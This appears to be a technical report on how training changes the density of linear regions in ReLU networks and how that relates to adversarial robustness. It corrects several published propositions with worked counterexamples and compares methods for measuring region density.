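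Dherin and colleagues argue that many common training choices, including penalties on large weights, added noise and the scale of the initial weights, control geometric complexity. Their account does not rely on region boundaries. Training could therefore lower both the average slope and LC, without either causing the other, because both depend on the size of the weights.

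## Theory of how training changes region density and robustness

Patel and Montúfar explain the late fall in local complexity (LC) by the size of the weights. They argue that training is lazy at first, and LC stays near its initial value. In their explanation, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, then drives the network toward the smallest weights that still classify the training data, and small weights limit LC. Parts of this argument are heuristic for ReLU networks. Its central inequality, Proposition 8, is false as printed, though a weaker bound holds. Whether small weights also make a network robust depends on the data, and on some datasets they make it less robust. The numerical examples below are new calculations.

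### While the weights barely move

Proposition 14 shows that in networks with one hidden layer, LC changes by at most $C\epsilon$ if training moves the parameters by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. The proof gives $C=n_1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, where $n_1$ is the number of hidden neurons and $\sigma$ is the bias noise.

This constant is too small, because the proof compares only the lengths of the weight vectors and ignores changes in the Gaussian factor. Take a single neuron with $w=2$, $\beta=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, and data very close to $x=0.55$. Raising $\beta$ to 1.01 raises LC from 4.84 to 5.32, a change of 0.48, while the printed constant allows 0.04. The proposition becomes correct if each neuron gets the constant

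$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\left(1+0.61\,\frac{\|w\|\sqrt{1+r^2}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest input and $\|w\|$ the largest value it takes on the way. LC is therefore stable in lazy training, but only if the weights and biases move by much less than $\sigma$. The proposition does not cover deeper networks.

Patel and Montúfar take the idea of an early lazy phase from Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. There, the parameters $\theta$ start at $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\alpha$ is large, and follow

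$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)-\lambda\theta,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. Until about time $(\ln\alpha)/\lambda$, the solution is close to $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\bar\theta$. The network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters, because their direction hardly changes. But their length shrinks a lot. With $\alpha=100$, the weights are down to a tenth of their initial size halfway through this phase, so the premise of Proposition 14 fails.

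LC can then change even though no boundary moves, because the fixed bias noise grows relative to the shrinking weights and biases. As in the earlier rescaling of $\max(0,2x-1)$, LC can fall if the boundary runs through the data and rise if the data lie to one side of it.

### The late transition

Shortly after time $(\ln\alpha)/\lambda$, the direction of the parameters approaches a solution of the first-order conditions (a KKT point) for the problem

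$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\mathcal N_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example},$$

where the labels $y_i$ are $1$ or $-1$. This is the smallest network that classifies all the training data with a margin of 1. A KKT point need not be the global minimum, just as a point with zero slope need not be the lowest point of a curve.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the transition with a ReLU network that learns addition modulo 97. The network fitted the training data within a million steps, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed near chance until it had trained about ten times as long. A larger initialization or weaker weight decay delayed this jump in accuracy.

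Their theorem does not apply to that network, because it requires the output to be twice continuously differentiable in the parameters, and ReLU is not differentiable at zero. Patel and Montúfar acknowledge this and call their use of the theorem heuristic. The theorem also requires that multiplying all parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$, which fails for networks with biases beyond the first hidden layer.

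The late phase can also make a network worse. Lyu and colleagues study a "diagonal linear" network, $f(x)=\sum_k(u_k^2-v_k^2)x_k$, which first reaches the linear classifier with the largest Euclidean margin and later moves toward the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. On data whose true classifier had a large Euclidean margin, its test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly 50% late in training.

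Robustness can change late in training without any change in linear regions, as it does in the same network, whose output is linear in $x$ throughout. In another experiment, three of 100,000 coordinates determined the label, every coordinate was $1$ or $-1$, and there were 256 training examples. With a margin of 1, the early classifier has a weight vector of length about $\sqrt{256/100{,}000}\approx0.051$, and its absolute weights sum to about 13. The sparse classifier that replaces it has weights of size 1 on three coordinates. The table gives the smallest change to a training example with margin 1 that can flip its classification.

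| Attacker's limit | Early classifier | Late classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the change | about 20 | 0.58 |
| Change per coordinate | about 0.08 | 0.33 |

The transition makes the network about four times as robust to one kind of attack and about 34 times less robust to the other.

### Representation cost and Proposition 8

The representation cost $R(f)$ of a function is the smallest parameter norm $\|\theta\|$ with which a given architecture can compute it on the data. Let $L$ be the number of weight matrices, including the one that leads to the output, and $n$ the largest hidden width. Patel and Montúfar's Proposition 8 can be written as

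$$\mathrm{LC}\le\frac{C_{\text{bias}}}{n_0}\,n^{\frac{1-L}{2}}\,L^{1-\frac L2}\,R(\mathcal N_\theta)^L.$$

If this were true, a function with a small representation cost would have to have low local complexity, and the bound would tighten as the network became wider.

The printed bound fails for a network whose $n$ hidden neurons together compute $\max(0,x)$, each with bias 0 and with incoming and outgoing weights of $1/\sqrt n$. The squared weights add up to 2 for every $n$, and no network with one hidden layer can compute the function with a smaller sum, so $R^2=2$. If the data lie very close to zero, each neuron contributes $C_{\text{bias}}/\sqrt n$ to LC, so LC is $C_{\text{bias}}\sqrt n$, while the printed bound is $2C_{\text{bias}}/\sqrt n$. For $n=100$ and $\sigma=0.1$, LC is 39.9, which exceeds the bound of 0.80.

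The factor that shrinks with width comes from an inequality that the proof uses in the wrong direction. The Schatten norm of a matrix with singular values $s_k$ is $\|A\|_p=(\sum_k s_k^p)^{1/p}$. The proof limits this norm for $p=2/L$ and then needs to limit the Frobenius norm. For an $n\times n$ matrix, the true relation is

$$\|A\|_F\le\|A\|_{2/L}\le n^{\frac{L-1}{2}}\|A\|_F,$$

but the proof places the factor $n^{(L-1)/2}$ in the left inequality. A matrix of rank one has a single nonzero singular value and both norms equal it, so the claim fails whenever $n>1$. The number of inputs $n_0$ is also on the wrong side, because the inequality from which the proof starts would multiply the bound by $n_0$ instead of dividing it.

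The last step of the proof replaces the norm of the network's actual weights with the smallest norm among all weights that compute the same function, on the grounds that the bound holds for all of them. But rescaling a neuron changes LC without changing the function. For example, $0.1\max(0,20x-10)$ computes the same function as $\max(0,2x-1)$, for which $R^2$ is at most 4.47. With one neuron the width factor is 1, so the printed bound is 17.8 for $\sigma=0.1$, but the first parameterization has an LC of 79.8 for data very close to $0.5$. A bound in terms of $R$ can therefore hold only at the parameters of smallest norm.

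To get a correct bound, one can use the weight norms directly. Switching neurons off never lengthens a vector, so the Frobenius norm of a layer's Jacobian is at most the product of the Frobenius norms of the weight matrices up to that layer. The geometric mean of their squares is never larger than the arithmetic mean. This gives

$$\|J_x\mathbf z_l\|_F\le\prod_{i=1}^l\|W_i\|_F\le\left(\frac1l\sum_{i=1}^l\|W_i\|_F^2\right)^{l/2},$$

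and together with the Frobenius bound on LC,

$$\mathrm{LC}\le C_{\text{bias}}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sqrt{n_l}\left(\frac1l\sum_{i=1}^l\|W_i\|_F^2\right)^{l/2}.$$

In the example with $n$ equal neurons, this bound equals the LC, so the factor $\sqrt{n_l}$ cannot be removed. Halving all the weights halves the first layer's term and divides the fourth layer's term by 16. Weight decay therefore lowers the upper bound on LC, but LC itself can still rise as weights and biases shrink together.

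### Low-rank weights and Proposition 9

Solutions to the minimum-norm problem also tend to have weight matrices of low rank. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) measures rank by the ratio of a matrix's Frobenius norm to its operator norm (its largest singular value). The square of this ratio, called the stable rank, is 1 for a matrix of rank one and $m$ for a matrix with $m$ equal nonzero singular values.

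Suppose some ReLU network with $k$ weight matrices, each of Frobenius norm at most $B$, classifies the training data with a margin of at least 1, and that at least one input has length 1 or less. A deeper network, with $L>k$ matrices, then has a minimum-norm solution in which the harmonic mean of the ratios is at most

$$\sqrt2\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt2}\right)^{k/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}.$$

The proof compares the minimum-norm solution with a deeper network built from the shallow one. The deeper network spreads the shallow network's total amplification over many layers, so every layer can have a small norm. The added layers only have to pass a positive or negative number forward, which takes two ReLU neurons. The minimum-norm solution can't have a larger norm than this comparison network, and its layers all have the same Frobenius norm $F$, so $F$ is also small. The operator norms can't all be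 small, because an input of length at most 1 has to produce an output of size at least 1. The Frobenius and operator norms must therefore be close to each other.

For $B=5$ and $k=3$, the limit on the ratio is 3.3 with five matrices and 1.6 with thirty. These limits correspond to stable ranks of about 11 and 2.7, so the result is informative mainly for very deep networks.

Patel and Montúfar combine this theorem with their own bound to get Proposition 9. With $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ for the smallest and largest operator norms among the layers, it states that at the global minimum

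$$\frac{1}{L\,s_{\max}}\left(\frac{n_0\,\mathrm{LC}}{C_{\text{bias}}\,n^{\frac{1-L}{2}}L^{1-\frac L2}}\right)^{1/L}-\gamma\le\sqrt2\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt2}\right)^{k/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}},$$

where $\gamma=F\,(1/\sqrt{s_{\min}}-1/\sqrt{s_{\max}})^2$ accounts for the difference between the arithmetic and harmonic means. They describe this as rigorous at the global minimum, but it relies on the same faulty Schatten inequality as Proposition 8. It would also be insensitive to LC, which enters through its $L$-th root. For $L=5$, a 32-fold fall in LC only halves the first term.

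A more direct bound follows from the argument of Timor and colleagues, because the right-hand side above also limits $F$ itself. Putting equal norms into the corrected bound gives

$$\mathrm{LC}\le C_{\text{bias}}\sqrt n\,\big(F+F^2+\dots+F^{L-1}\big).$$

For $B=5$ and $k=3$, the sum in parentheses is at most 170 with five matrices but about 3.8 million with thirty. This bound on LC therefore gets worse with depth, even though the rank result improves. The bound is probably very loose for deep networks, because the layers added in the comparison network create region boundaries only near the decision boundary, where the output is zero, and the amount does not grow with depth.

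Training may also fail to reach the global minimum, because the theorem of Lyu and colleagues guarantees only a KKT point. The theorem of Timor and colleagues is for networks without biases.

Timor and colleagues prove the opposite of a low-rank bias for shallow networks trained with squared loss. Their networks have two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and are trained on two examples whose inputs are more than 90 degrees apart. A solution with a rank-1 first-layer matrix exists, but training from small weights never converges to it. They also ran this setup numerically 288 times. The loss became negligible in 79 runs, all of which ended with a first-layer matrix of rank 2.

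### Weight decay and Corollary 10

Corollary 10, which Patel and Montúfar label informal, relates LC to the weight decay strength $\lambda$. They assume that late in training the parameter norm is proportional to $(\ln(1/\lambda))^{1/L}$, and Proposition 8 then gives a bound on LC proportional to $\ln(1/\lambda)$.

The assumed rate is plausible. With an exponential loss, an output of size $q$ gives a loss of about $e^{-q}$, and enlarging the weights stops lowering the regularized loss roughly when $e^{-q}$ falls to $\lambda$. Since $q$ grows as the $L$-th power of the weights, the weight norm is about $(\ln(1/\lambda))^{1/L}$.

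The corollary still holds after Proposition 8 is corrected, with a slightly better rate. Hidden layers involve at most $L-1$ of the matrices, so the corrected bound grows as $(\ln(1/\lambda))^{(L-1)/L}$, although its constant now increases with width. Both versions depend only weakly on weight decay. Raising $\lambda$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ halves $\ln(1/\lambda)$ and lowers the corrected bound by a factor of about 1.7 when $L=5$. Patel and Montúfar find a lower LC under stronger weight decay, but the bound is too loose to predict the size of the decrease.

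Without weight decay, the weights keep growing as the loss approaches zero, so a bound based on the weight norm goes to infinity. Timor and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that the direction of the weights still converges to a KKT point of the same problem.

### Small-norm solutions that are easy to attack

If small weights led to low rank, low rank to few boundaries and few boundaries to robustness, then the minimum-norm solution would be hard to attack. A dataset of nearly orthogonal examples shows where this reasoning fails. Take 100 inputs in 10,000 dimensions, all at right angles to one another and of length $\sqrt d=100$, half of them with each label. One way to classify them is to average the examples, each multiplied by its label:

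$$f_{\text{avg}}(x)=\frac1d\sum_j y_j\langle x_j,x\rangle,$$

which two ReLU neurons can compute as $\max(0,f)-\max(0,-f)$. Another is to give every example its own neuron:

$$f_{\text{sep}}(x)=\sum_j y_j\max\Big(0,\ \frac2d\langle x_j,x\rangle-1\Big).$$

Both classify every example with a margin of exactly 1, and in both every pre-activation is exactly 1 away from its threshold.

| Quantity | Averaging | One neuron per example |
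|---|---|---|
| Smallest squared weight norm | 0.4 | 4 |
| Rank of the hidden layer | 1 | 100 |
| LC near the data, $\sigma=1$ | 0.048 | 0.48 |
| Gradient length at the data | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Distance to a change of class | 10 | 50 |

The averaging network has smaller weights, lower rank and lower LC than the other network, but a perturbation one fifth as long is enough to change its prediction. Its LC is one tenth of the other network's at every noise level. The weight norms in the table exclude biases, and including them would widen the gap in norms.

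Averaging is vulnerable because an attacker can move a little toward all the examples of the other class at once, and the small contributions add up. In the separate network, a neuron does not respond to such a movement until it crosses the threshold. Total variation (TV), the average gradient length, correctly ranks the two networks by robustness because they have the same margin and their gradients stay constant over the relevant distance. The example is therefore consistent with Theorem 7 and the other corrected inequalities, but it shows that low rank or low LC does not imply robustness.

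*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that training leads to fragile solutions on data of this kind, for networks with one hidden layer and nearly orthogonal inputs of length $\sqrt d$. At every KKT point of the minimum-norm problem, each training example has an adversarial perturbation of length about $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, but other networks classify the same data and withstand perturbations of a length proportional to $\sqrt d$. For $d=10{,}000$, $d^{1/4}$ is 10, the same as for the averaging network.

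This result concerns robustness at the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new examples from clusters whose centres are nearly uncorrelated. The trained networks generalize well even with far more neurons than they need, but they are not robust. Robust networks do exist in this setting. For $k$ clusters with centres of length $\sqrt d$, the averaging calculation gives a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/k}$, so the network gets easier to attack as $k$ grows.

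*Feature Averaging* (2024) studies a setting in which gradient descent makes each hidden neuron's weight vector a weighted average of the useful features, instead of assigning different features to different neurons. This form of feature learning compresses the representation, but it leaves the network vulnerable to adversarial examples because it discards the distinctions that a robust classifier would use.

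These results do not formally contradict the low-rank theorem of Timor and colleagues, because the fragile solutions of Vardi and Frei have one hidden layer and the theorem is informative only for networks with many. A deep minimum-norm network could have low rank and be robust on the same data. But the argument from low rank to robustness does not depend on depth, so the shallow counterexamples show that it needs another condition, such as a small gradient relative to the margin.

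The theorems on KKT points also describe the limit of very long training, but training usually stops well before that limit. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies, from the viewpoint of robustness, how fast gradient descent approaches such limits.

### A different activation on the same data

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, show that the outcome of training on clustered data depends on the activation function. They prove that if the ReLU is replaced with a polynomial version, which raises a neuron's positive signal to a power, training produces a network with one hidden layer that generalizes and is robust.

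A calculation with 100 orthogonal cluster centres of length 1, one neuron per centre and no thresholds shows why. With ordinary ReLUs, an attacker who starts at one centre can change the classification by moving slightly toward all 50 centres of the other class, a total distance of $1/\sqrt{51}\approx0.14$. If the neurons square their signals, the small contributions become negligible and the attacker has to move 0.71. This is half the distance to the nearest centre of the other class, and no classifier can do better at both centres.

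This result does not support the link between region density and robustness, because the squared activation produces no linear regions. The gradient of such a network changes continuously, so its region boundary, as Patel and Montúfar define it, is empty whether or not the network is robust. The result does show that the fragility in the earlier theorems comes from the combination of data, activation and training, not from training alone.

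### Lazy training and unused input directions

In *Adversarial Robustness Is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022), Wang, Ullah and colleagues show that wide networks whose weights stay close to their random initialization during training generalize well but remain vulnerable to attacks that take a single gradient step on the input.

We can estimate the size of the perturbation from the random networks of Dirksen and colleagues, whose gradient has length about $\sqrt d$ at a typical input. For an input of length $\sqrt d$, the output is also of order $\sqrt d$, so a step of length about 1 along the gradient can change the output's sign. With 784 inputs, the input has length 28, and the step still has length about 1. According to Dirksen and colleagues, proofs that adversarial examples exist in random, lazy or trained networks all work by showing that the gradient is long.

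The result fits Patel and Montúfar's account, in which networks become robust only after the lazy phase. But a large initial gradient explains the fragility without involving region boundaries, so the result is not evidence that local complexity is the cause.

The account is better supported when the data occupy only some of the input directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows that when inputs lie on a low-dimensional linear subspace, standard training leaves large gradients orthogonal to the subspace, and small perturbations in those directions can change the predicted class.

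The loss gradient for a first-layer weight vector is always a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace. The part of the weight vector outside the subspace, $w_\perp$, keeps its random initial value unless weight decay shrinks it:

$$w_\perp(t)=e^{-\lambda t}\,w_\perp(0).$$

If there are $m$ unused directions and the rest of the network stays close to its random initialization, the gradient's component outside the subspace has length about $\sqrt m$. An attacker then needs a perturbation of roughly the margin divided by $\sqrt m$. At time $5/\lambda$, weight decay has reduced the first-layer weights in these directions to 0.7% of their initial size, so the same attack needs a perturbation about 150 times as long if nothing else changes.

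Melamed and colleagues likewise find that a smaller initialization or a penalty on large weights makes the network more robust to perturbations outside the subspace. The same process reduces the first layer's approximate rank to at most the dimension of the data, and the upper bound on LC falls as the weight vectors get shorter. Robustness rises as rank falls here because the network loses directions that carry no information about the class, whereas the averaging network loses directions that separate the examples.

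## Ways of measuring region density in trained networks

Researchers estimate region density near the data by sampling the formula for local complexity (LC), counting the neurons that switch on or off in a small neighbourhood of each data point, counting switches along paths through the input space, or mapping two-dimensional slices exactly. Two of these measures are called local complexity, but one can fall while the other rises. The worked examples below, and any estimates without a named source, are new calculations.

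### Why nobody counts every region

An algorithm that could always tell whether a ReLU network has more than one linear region could also tell whether a logical formula can be satisfied, which is a hard problem. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by converting a formula with $n$ true-or-false variables into a network with $n$ inputs and two hidden layers. Each combination of truth values is a corner of the unit cube. The network outputs zero everywhere except in small boxes around the corners that satisfy the formula, so it has a single region exactly when no corner satisfies it. For the formula "not $x_1$, and either $x_1$ or $x_2$", the only box with a nonzero output is at $(0,1)$.

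With 20 variables, the cube has about a million corners, and the box around each has a volume of about $4\times10^{-21}$, so random inputs would almost never land in one of these boxes.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that for networks with three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to approximate the number of regions even within a factor exponential in the number of inputs. This result holds for the definitions of a region that depend only on the function the network computes. Polynomial memory is enough to count the regions under three of the six definitions. For networks with one hidden layer, an efficient algorithm can decide whether there is more than one region, but it is not known whether the number can be approximated efficiently.

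These results concern the worst case over the whole input space. Regions far from the data don't affect an average density around it.

### Sampling the formula for LC

Patel and Montúfar estimate LC directly from the formula in their Theorem 2. They add random noise to the biases, pass test inputs through the perturbed network, compute the input gradient of every neuron, and average the formula's sum over inputs and noise draws. The draws make no difference for first-layer neurons, because their gradients are fixed and the bias density in the formula already accounts for each neuron's own noise. In later layers, the noise changes which earlier neurons are active, which changes the gradients. The estimate is an upper bound on LC because it omits the indicator for neurons that reach the output.

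The gradients are the main cost. For 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 200 neurons, computing all the Jacobians takes about 94 million multiplications per input and noise draw, 340 times as many as evaluating the network. A cheaper method would use a random vector $u$ with independent standard Gaussian entries, for which

$$\|\nabla z_i(x)\|=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\mathbb E_u\,|\nabla z_i(x)\cdot u|.$$

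One pass through the network computes $\nabla z_i\cdot u$ for all neurons and takes about as much computation as an ordinary evaluation. This method adds sampling error, which shrinks as one averages over more vectors $u$.

With a smaller noise level $\sigma$, the estimate locates boundaries more precisely, but fewer test points contribute to it. For the single neuron with $w=2$, $\beta=1$ and data uniform on $[0,1]$, 1000 test points give a standard error of about 7% at $\sigma=0.1$ and 75% at $\sigma=0.001$.

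Around an isolated straight boundary, doubling $\sigma$ makes the band of high density twice as wide and half as high. Patel and Montúfar compared different kinds and levels of noise only on maps of the rabbit network, so they did not test how much the choice affects LC curves for image classifiers.

### Counting neurons that switch near a data point

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, use a measure that needs no gradients. They also call it local complexity; "neighbourhood count" avoids the confusion. Around a data point $x$, they choose $P$ random directions $v_1,\dots,v_P$ at right angles to one another and take the $2P$ points

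$$x\pm r\,v_p,\qquad p=1,\dots,P.$$

One method passes the vertices of a cross-polytope (a diamond for $P=2$, an octahedron for $P=3$) through the network and counts, in each layer, the neurons whose pre-activation is above the threshold at some vertices and below it at others.

Take $x=(0,0)$, $r=0.1$ and two diagonal directions, so the vertices are at $(\pm0.07,\pm0.07)$. Three first-layer neurons have pre-activations $x_1$, $-x_1$ and $x_2$, with thresholds 0, 0 and 0.2. A second-layer neuron adds the outputs of the first two, which gives $|x_1|$, and has a threshold of 0.05.

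| Vertex | $x_1>0$ | $-x_1>0$ | $x_2>0.2$ | $\lvert x_1\rvert>0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.07,0.07)$ | on | off | off | on |
| $(0.07,-0.07)$ | on | off | off | on |
| $(-0.07,0.07)$ | off | on | off | on |
| $(-0.07,-0.07)$ | off | on | off | on |
| Counted | yes | yes | no | no |

The count is 2, but the second-layer neuron also switches inside the neighbourhood, at $x_1=\pm0.05$. The method doesn't count this switch because the first layer folds the neighbourhood at $x_1=0$, which puts all four vertices on the same side of the neuron's threshold. If the directions were along the axes, two vertices would have $x_1=0$ and the count would be 3.

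The neighbourhood count can be lower than the true number of neurons that switch in the neighbourhood but never higher, because a neuron that is on at one vertex and off at another must switch somewhere between them.

Humayun and colleagues usually set $r=0.005$ and $P=25$, but they lowered $r$ to $10^{-4}$ for a residual network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They checked how much the layers of a convolutional network distort a neighbourhood by measuring the distance between the neighbourhood's vertices at each layer. The distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for large radii but stayed low for $r\le0.014$, so the usual radius is in the low-distortion range, at least for that network.

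The count reaches much less far than $r$. It registers a first-layer neuron only if

$$|w\cdot x-b|<r\max_p|w\cdot v_p|.$$

In 784 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to $w$. The best aligned of 25 random directions typically has only 8% of its length along $w$, so with $r=0.005$ a boundary has to be within about 0.0004 of the data point to be counted. Using all 784 directions would raise the 8% to only about 12%. This fits a test in which Humayun and colleagues increased $P$ for a random network with 784 inputs and the count levelled off.

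They also tested the method on a linear network without biases, where it found every neuron's boundary at the origin, even with $P=2$. This test could not have failed, because the pre-activations at $rv_p$ and $-rv_p$ always have opposite signs. A comparison with exact region counts is more informative. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST and computed both counts around 500 training images at 20 points during training. The two curves had similar shapes, which supports using the neighbourhood count to follow trends, although it counts neurons rather than regions.

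The method is fast, taking about 28 seconds to process 1000 ImageNet images with an 18-layer residual network on one graphics card. Humayun and colleagues also apply it to networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. Such networks have no linear regions, so for them the measure only counts the pre-activations that change sign near the data.

### Crossings along a path

Another approach follows a line or curve through the input space and counts how often the activation pattern changes. According to *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022), Raghu and co-authors (2017) and Novak and co-authors (2018) did this by sampling equally spaced points and counting the distinct patterns. This misses regions that lie entirely between two neighboring samples. On the three-neuron network with breakpoints at 0, 1 and 2, sampling at $-0.5$, $0.9$ and $2.3$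 finds three regions and misses the one between 1 and 2. Finer sampling misses fewer regions but takes more computation.

Gamba and colleagues instead compute where the next boundary is. Starting at $x$ and moving in direction $d$, neuron $i$ would switch after a step of

$$\lambda_i=\frac{b_i-z_i(x)}{\nabla z_i(x)\cdot d}$$

if no other neuron switched first. They take the smallest positive step, cross that boundary, update the activation pattern and repeat. From $-0.5$, the steps in the example are 0.5, 1 and 1, and the method finds all four regions. In practice they set a minimum step of $10^{-6}$ for numerical stability. About 2% of the regions they found were no longer than that.

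The number of boundaries a path crosses depends on its direction, because a line crosses few boundaries that run nearly parallel to it. In 784 dimensions, a random line crosses on average about 0.028 boundaries per unit length for each unit of boundary density, so a density of 100 produces about three crossings per unit length. Novak and co-authors kept most of each path near realistic images by shifting a training image step by step in a circle. They found that the density of regions along these paths correlated only weakly with how well networks generalize, while a measure of the output's sensitivity to the input correlated better.

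### Exact maps of two-dimensional slices

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes every region inside a chosen polygon in a plane, such as the plane through three training images. Each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line in this plane. The algorithm finds every point where these lines cross one another or the polygon's edges, sorts the points along each line, and connects neighbouring points to form a graph. The smallest closed loops in the graph enclose the first layer's regions. Within each region, the input to the second layer is an affine function of position, so second-layer neurons also switch along straight lines, and the algorithm subdivides the region in the same way. It continues to the last layer and can also trace the decision boundary.

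With $n$ lines there can be up to $1+n+n(n-1)/2$ regions, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the width. In one test by Humayun and colleagues, a random layer of 1000 neurons with 8002 inputs took 134 seconds and produced 132,000 regions. VGG16, a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, took about seven minutes for only 1000 regions.

They also trained two identical networks, one to represent the distance to a simple outline in an image and the other to represent the distance to a convoluted outline. The map for the convoluted outline had far more regions. Because these networks have only two inputs, each map shows the entire partition of the area of interest.

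For image classifiers, a slice leaves out nearly all directions. A boundary parallel to the slice never appears in it, even if the boundary is extremely close to a training image. Other boundaries look farther away than they are. In a random plane through a 784-dimensional space, the distance from a data point to a typical boundary is about 22 times the true shortest distance. A plane through three training images is not random, but most of its points are blends of images that are not in the data. *SplineCam* therefore shows exactly how one slice is divided, but a statistic for the whole dataset would need many slices. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices to future research.

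### Region density or variation across regions

Gamba and colleagues tested whether the number of regions describes how nonlinear a trained network is. Their alternative, absolute deviation, compares the output along a path with a straight line between the outputs at the two ends. It is the integral

$$\int_\pi|f(x)-a(x)|\,dx,$$

where $\pi$ is the path and $a$ the straight-line interpolation. Many tiny regions with nearly the same slope add little to this integral, while two large regions with very different slopes can add a lot.

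They trained an eight-layer VGG network and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and measured both quantities along 1024 closed paths made from shifted training images. They trained some networks to memorize random labels, which should require a more nonlinear function. They trained others on randomly altered copies of the images (data augmentation), which should make the function smoother. The table gives the share of paths on which each quantity was higher for the network expected to be more nonlinear.

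| Expected more nonlinear | Expected less nonlinear | Deviation, VGG | Density, VGG | Deviation, residual | Density, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels random | Correct labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| No augmentation | Augmentation | 98% | 66% | 100% | 3% |
| Trained | Untrained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

When the labels were randomized, region density increased in one architecture and decreased in the other. Across paths, the rank correlation between region density and absolute deviation was between $-0.15$ and $0.27$.

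A further experiment varied the width of the residual network, with 20% of the training labels wrong. As width increased, test error rose to a peak when the network was just wide enough to fit all the labels, then fell. Absolute deviation followed the same rise and fall, while region density kept increasing. Past the peak, wider networks therefore had more regions, but neighbouring regions were more alike.

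This is strong evidence against using a raw region count as a general measure of complexity, especially when comparing networks of different sizes. It is weaker evidence that absolute deviation measures complexity correctly. Multiplying a network's outputs by 10 multiplies its deviation by 10 without changing any predicted class, so networks that memorize random labels could score higher partly because their outputs are larger. Deviation also does not measure vulnerability to attack, since a steep affine function has a deviation of zero even though a small change in its input can change the sign of its output. Gamba and colleagues did not test robustness, so their results do not show whether region density predicts it.

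### What each measure responds to

When $\sigma$ and $r$ are small, LC and the neighbourhood count both depend on the density of boundary around the data. LC usually approaches this density as $\sigma$ goes to zero. For small $r$, 784 inputs and $P=25$, the expected neighbourhood count is about $0.16\,r$ times the density, if folding is negligible and all neurons affect the output. An average count of 1 at $r=0.005$ then corresponds to a density of roughly 1200.

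At ordinary settings, LC and the neighbourhood count cover different distances. LC includes boundaries within a few multiples of $\sigma/\|\nabla z_i\|$, which changes with the scale of the weights. The neighbourhood count uses a neighbourhood of fixed size and counts each neuron as 1 or 0, however steep its pre-activation is.

The measures can give conflicting results for the single neuron $v\max(0,wx-\beta)$. At the start, $w=0.5$, $\beta=0.025$ and $v=2$, so the neuron's breakpoint is at $x=0.05$. All data are very close to $x=0$, and the path runs from $-1$ to $1$.

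| Change | LC, $\sigma=0.1$ | Neighbourhood count, $r=0.06$ | Crossings | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Halve $w$ and $\beta$, double $v$ | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Double $w$, halve $v$, move the breakpoint to 0.07 | 3.12 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Multiply $v$ by 10 | 1.93 | 1 | 1 | 4.99 |
| Add a neuron with a breakpoint at $-0.05$ and almost no output weight | 3.87 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

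Rescaling the neuron without changing its function affects only LC. Moving the breakpoint away from the data lowers the neighbourhood count to zero, but LC rises because the incoming weight has doubled. Patel and Montúfar's theorems concern LC, but the late fall that prompted their work was in the neighbourhood count. A fall in the neighbourhood count therefore supports their theory only if LC also falls in the same network.

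## Experiments that follow region density and robustness through training

Late in training, region boundaries become rarer near the data while accuracy on adversarial examples rises. Humayun and colleagues found this with the neighbourhood count, and Patel and Montúfar found it again with local complexity (LC). Tests with attacks stronger than projected gradient descent (PGD) suggest that at least part of the gain in robustness is real. But total variation (TV), which should link region density to robustness in Patel and Montúfar's theory, rises in some of the same runs, and other networks remain easy to attack after comparably long training. Calculations without a named source are new to this report.

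### Robustness long after test accuracy levels off

Humayun and colleagues asked whether a network that shows no grokking on its test set might still improve on harder inputs late in training. After each training step, they attacked the test data with PGD and recorded the network's accuracy on the altered inputs. They use the term "delayed robustness" for a rise in this accuracy long after ordinary test accuracy has levelled off.

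They trained a fully connected network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and a 12-layer transformer to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, throughout, and weight decay, with a strength of 0.01, only on MNIST.

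The attacks could change each input coordinate by at most 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 or 0.20. They used a step size of 0.0156 and took 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. Ten steps can change a coordinate by at most 0.156, so an attack that starts at the original image cannot reach the limits of 0.16 and 0.20. Accuracy at these two limits may therefore overstate robustness on the datasets other than MNIST.

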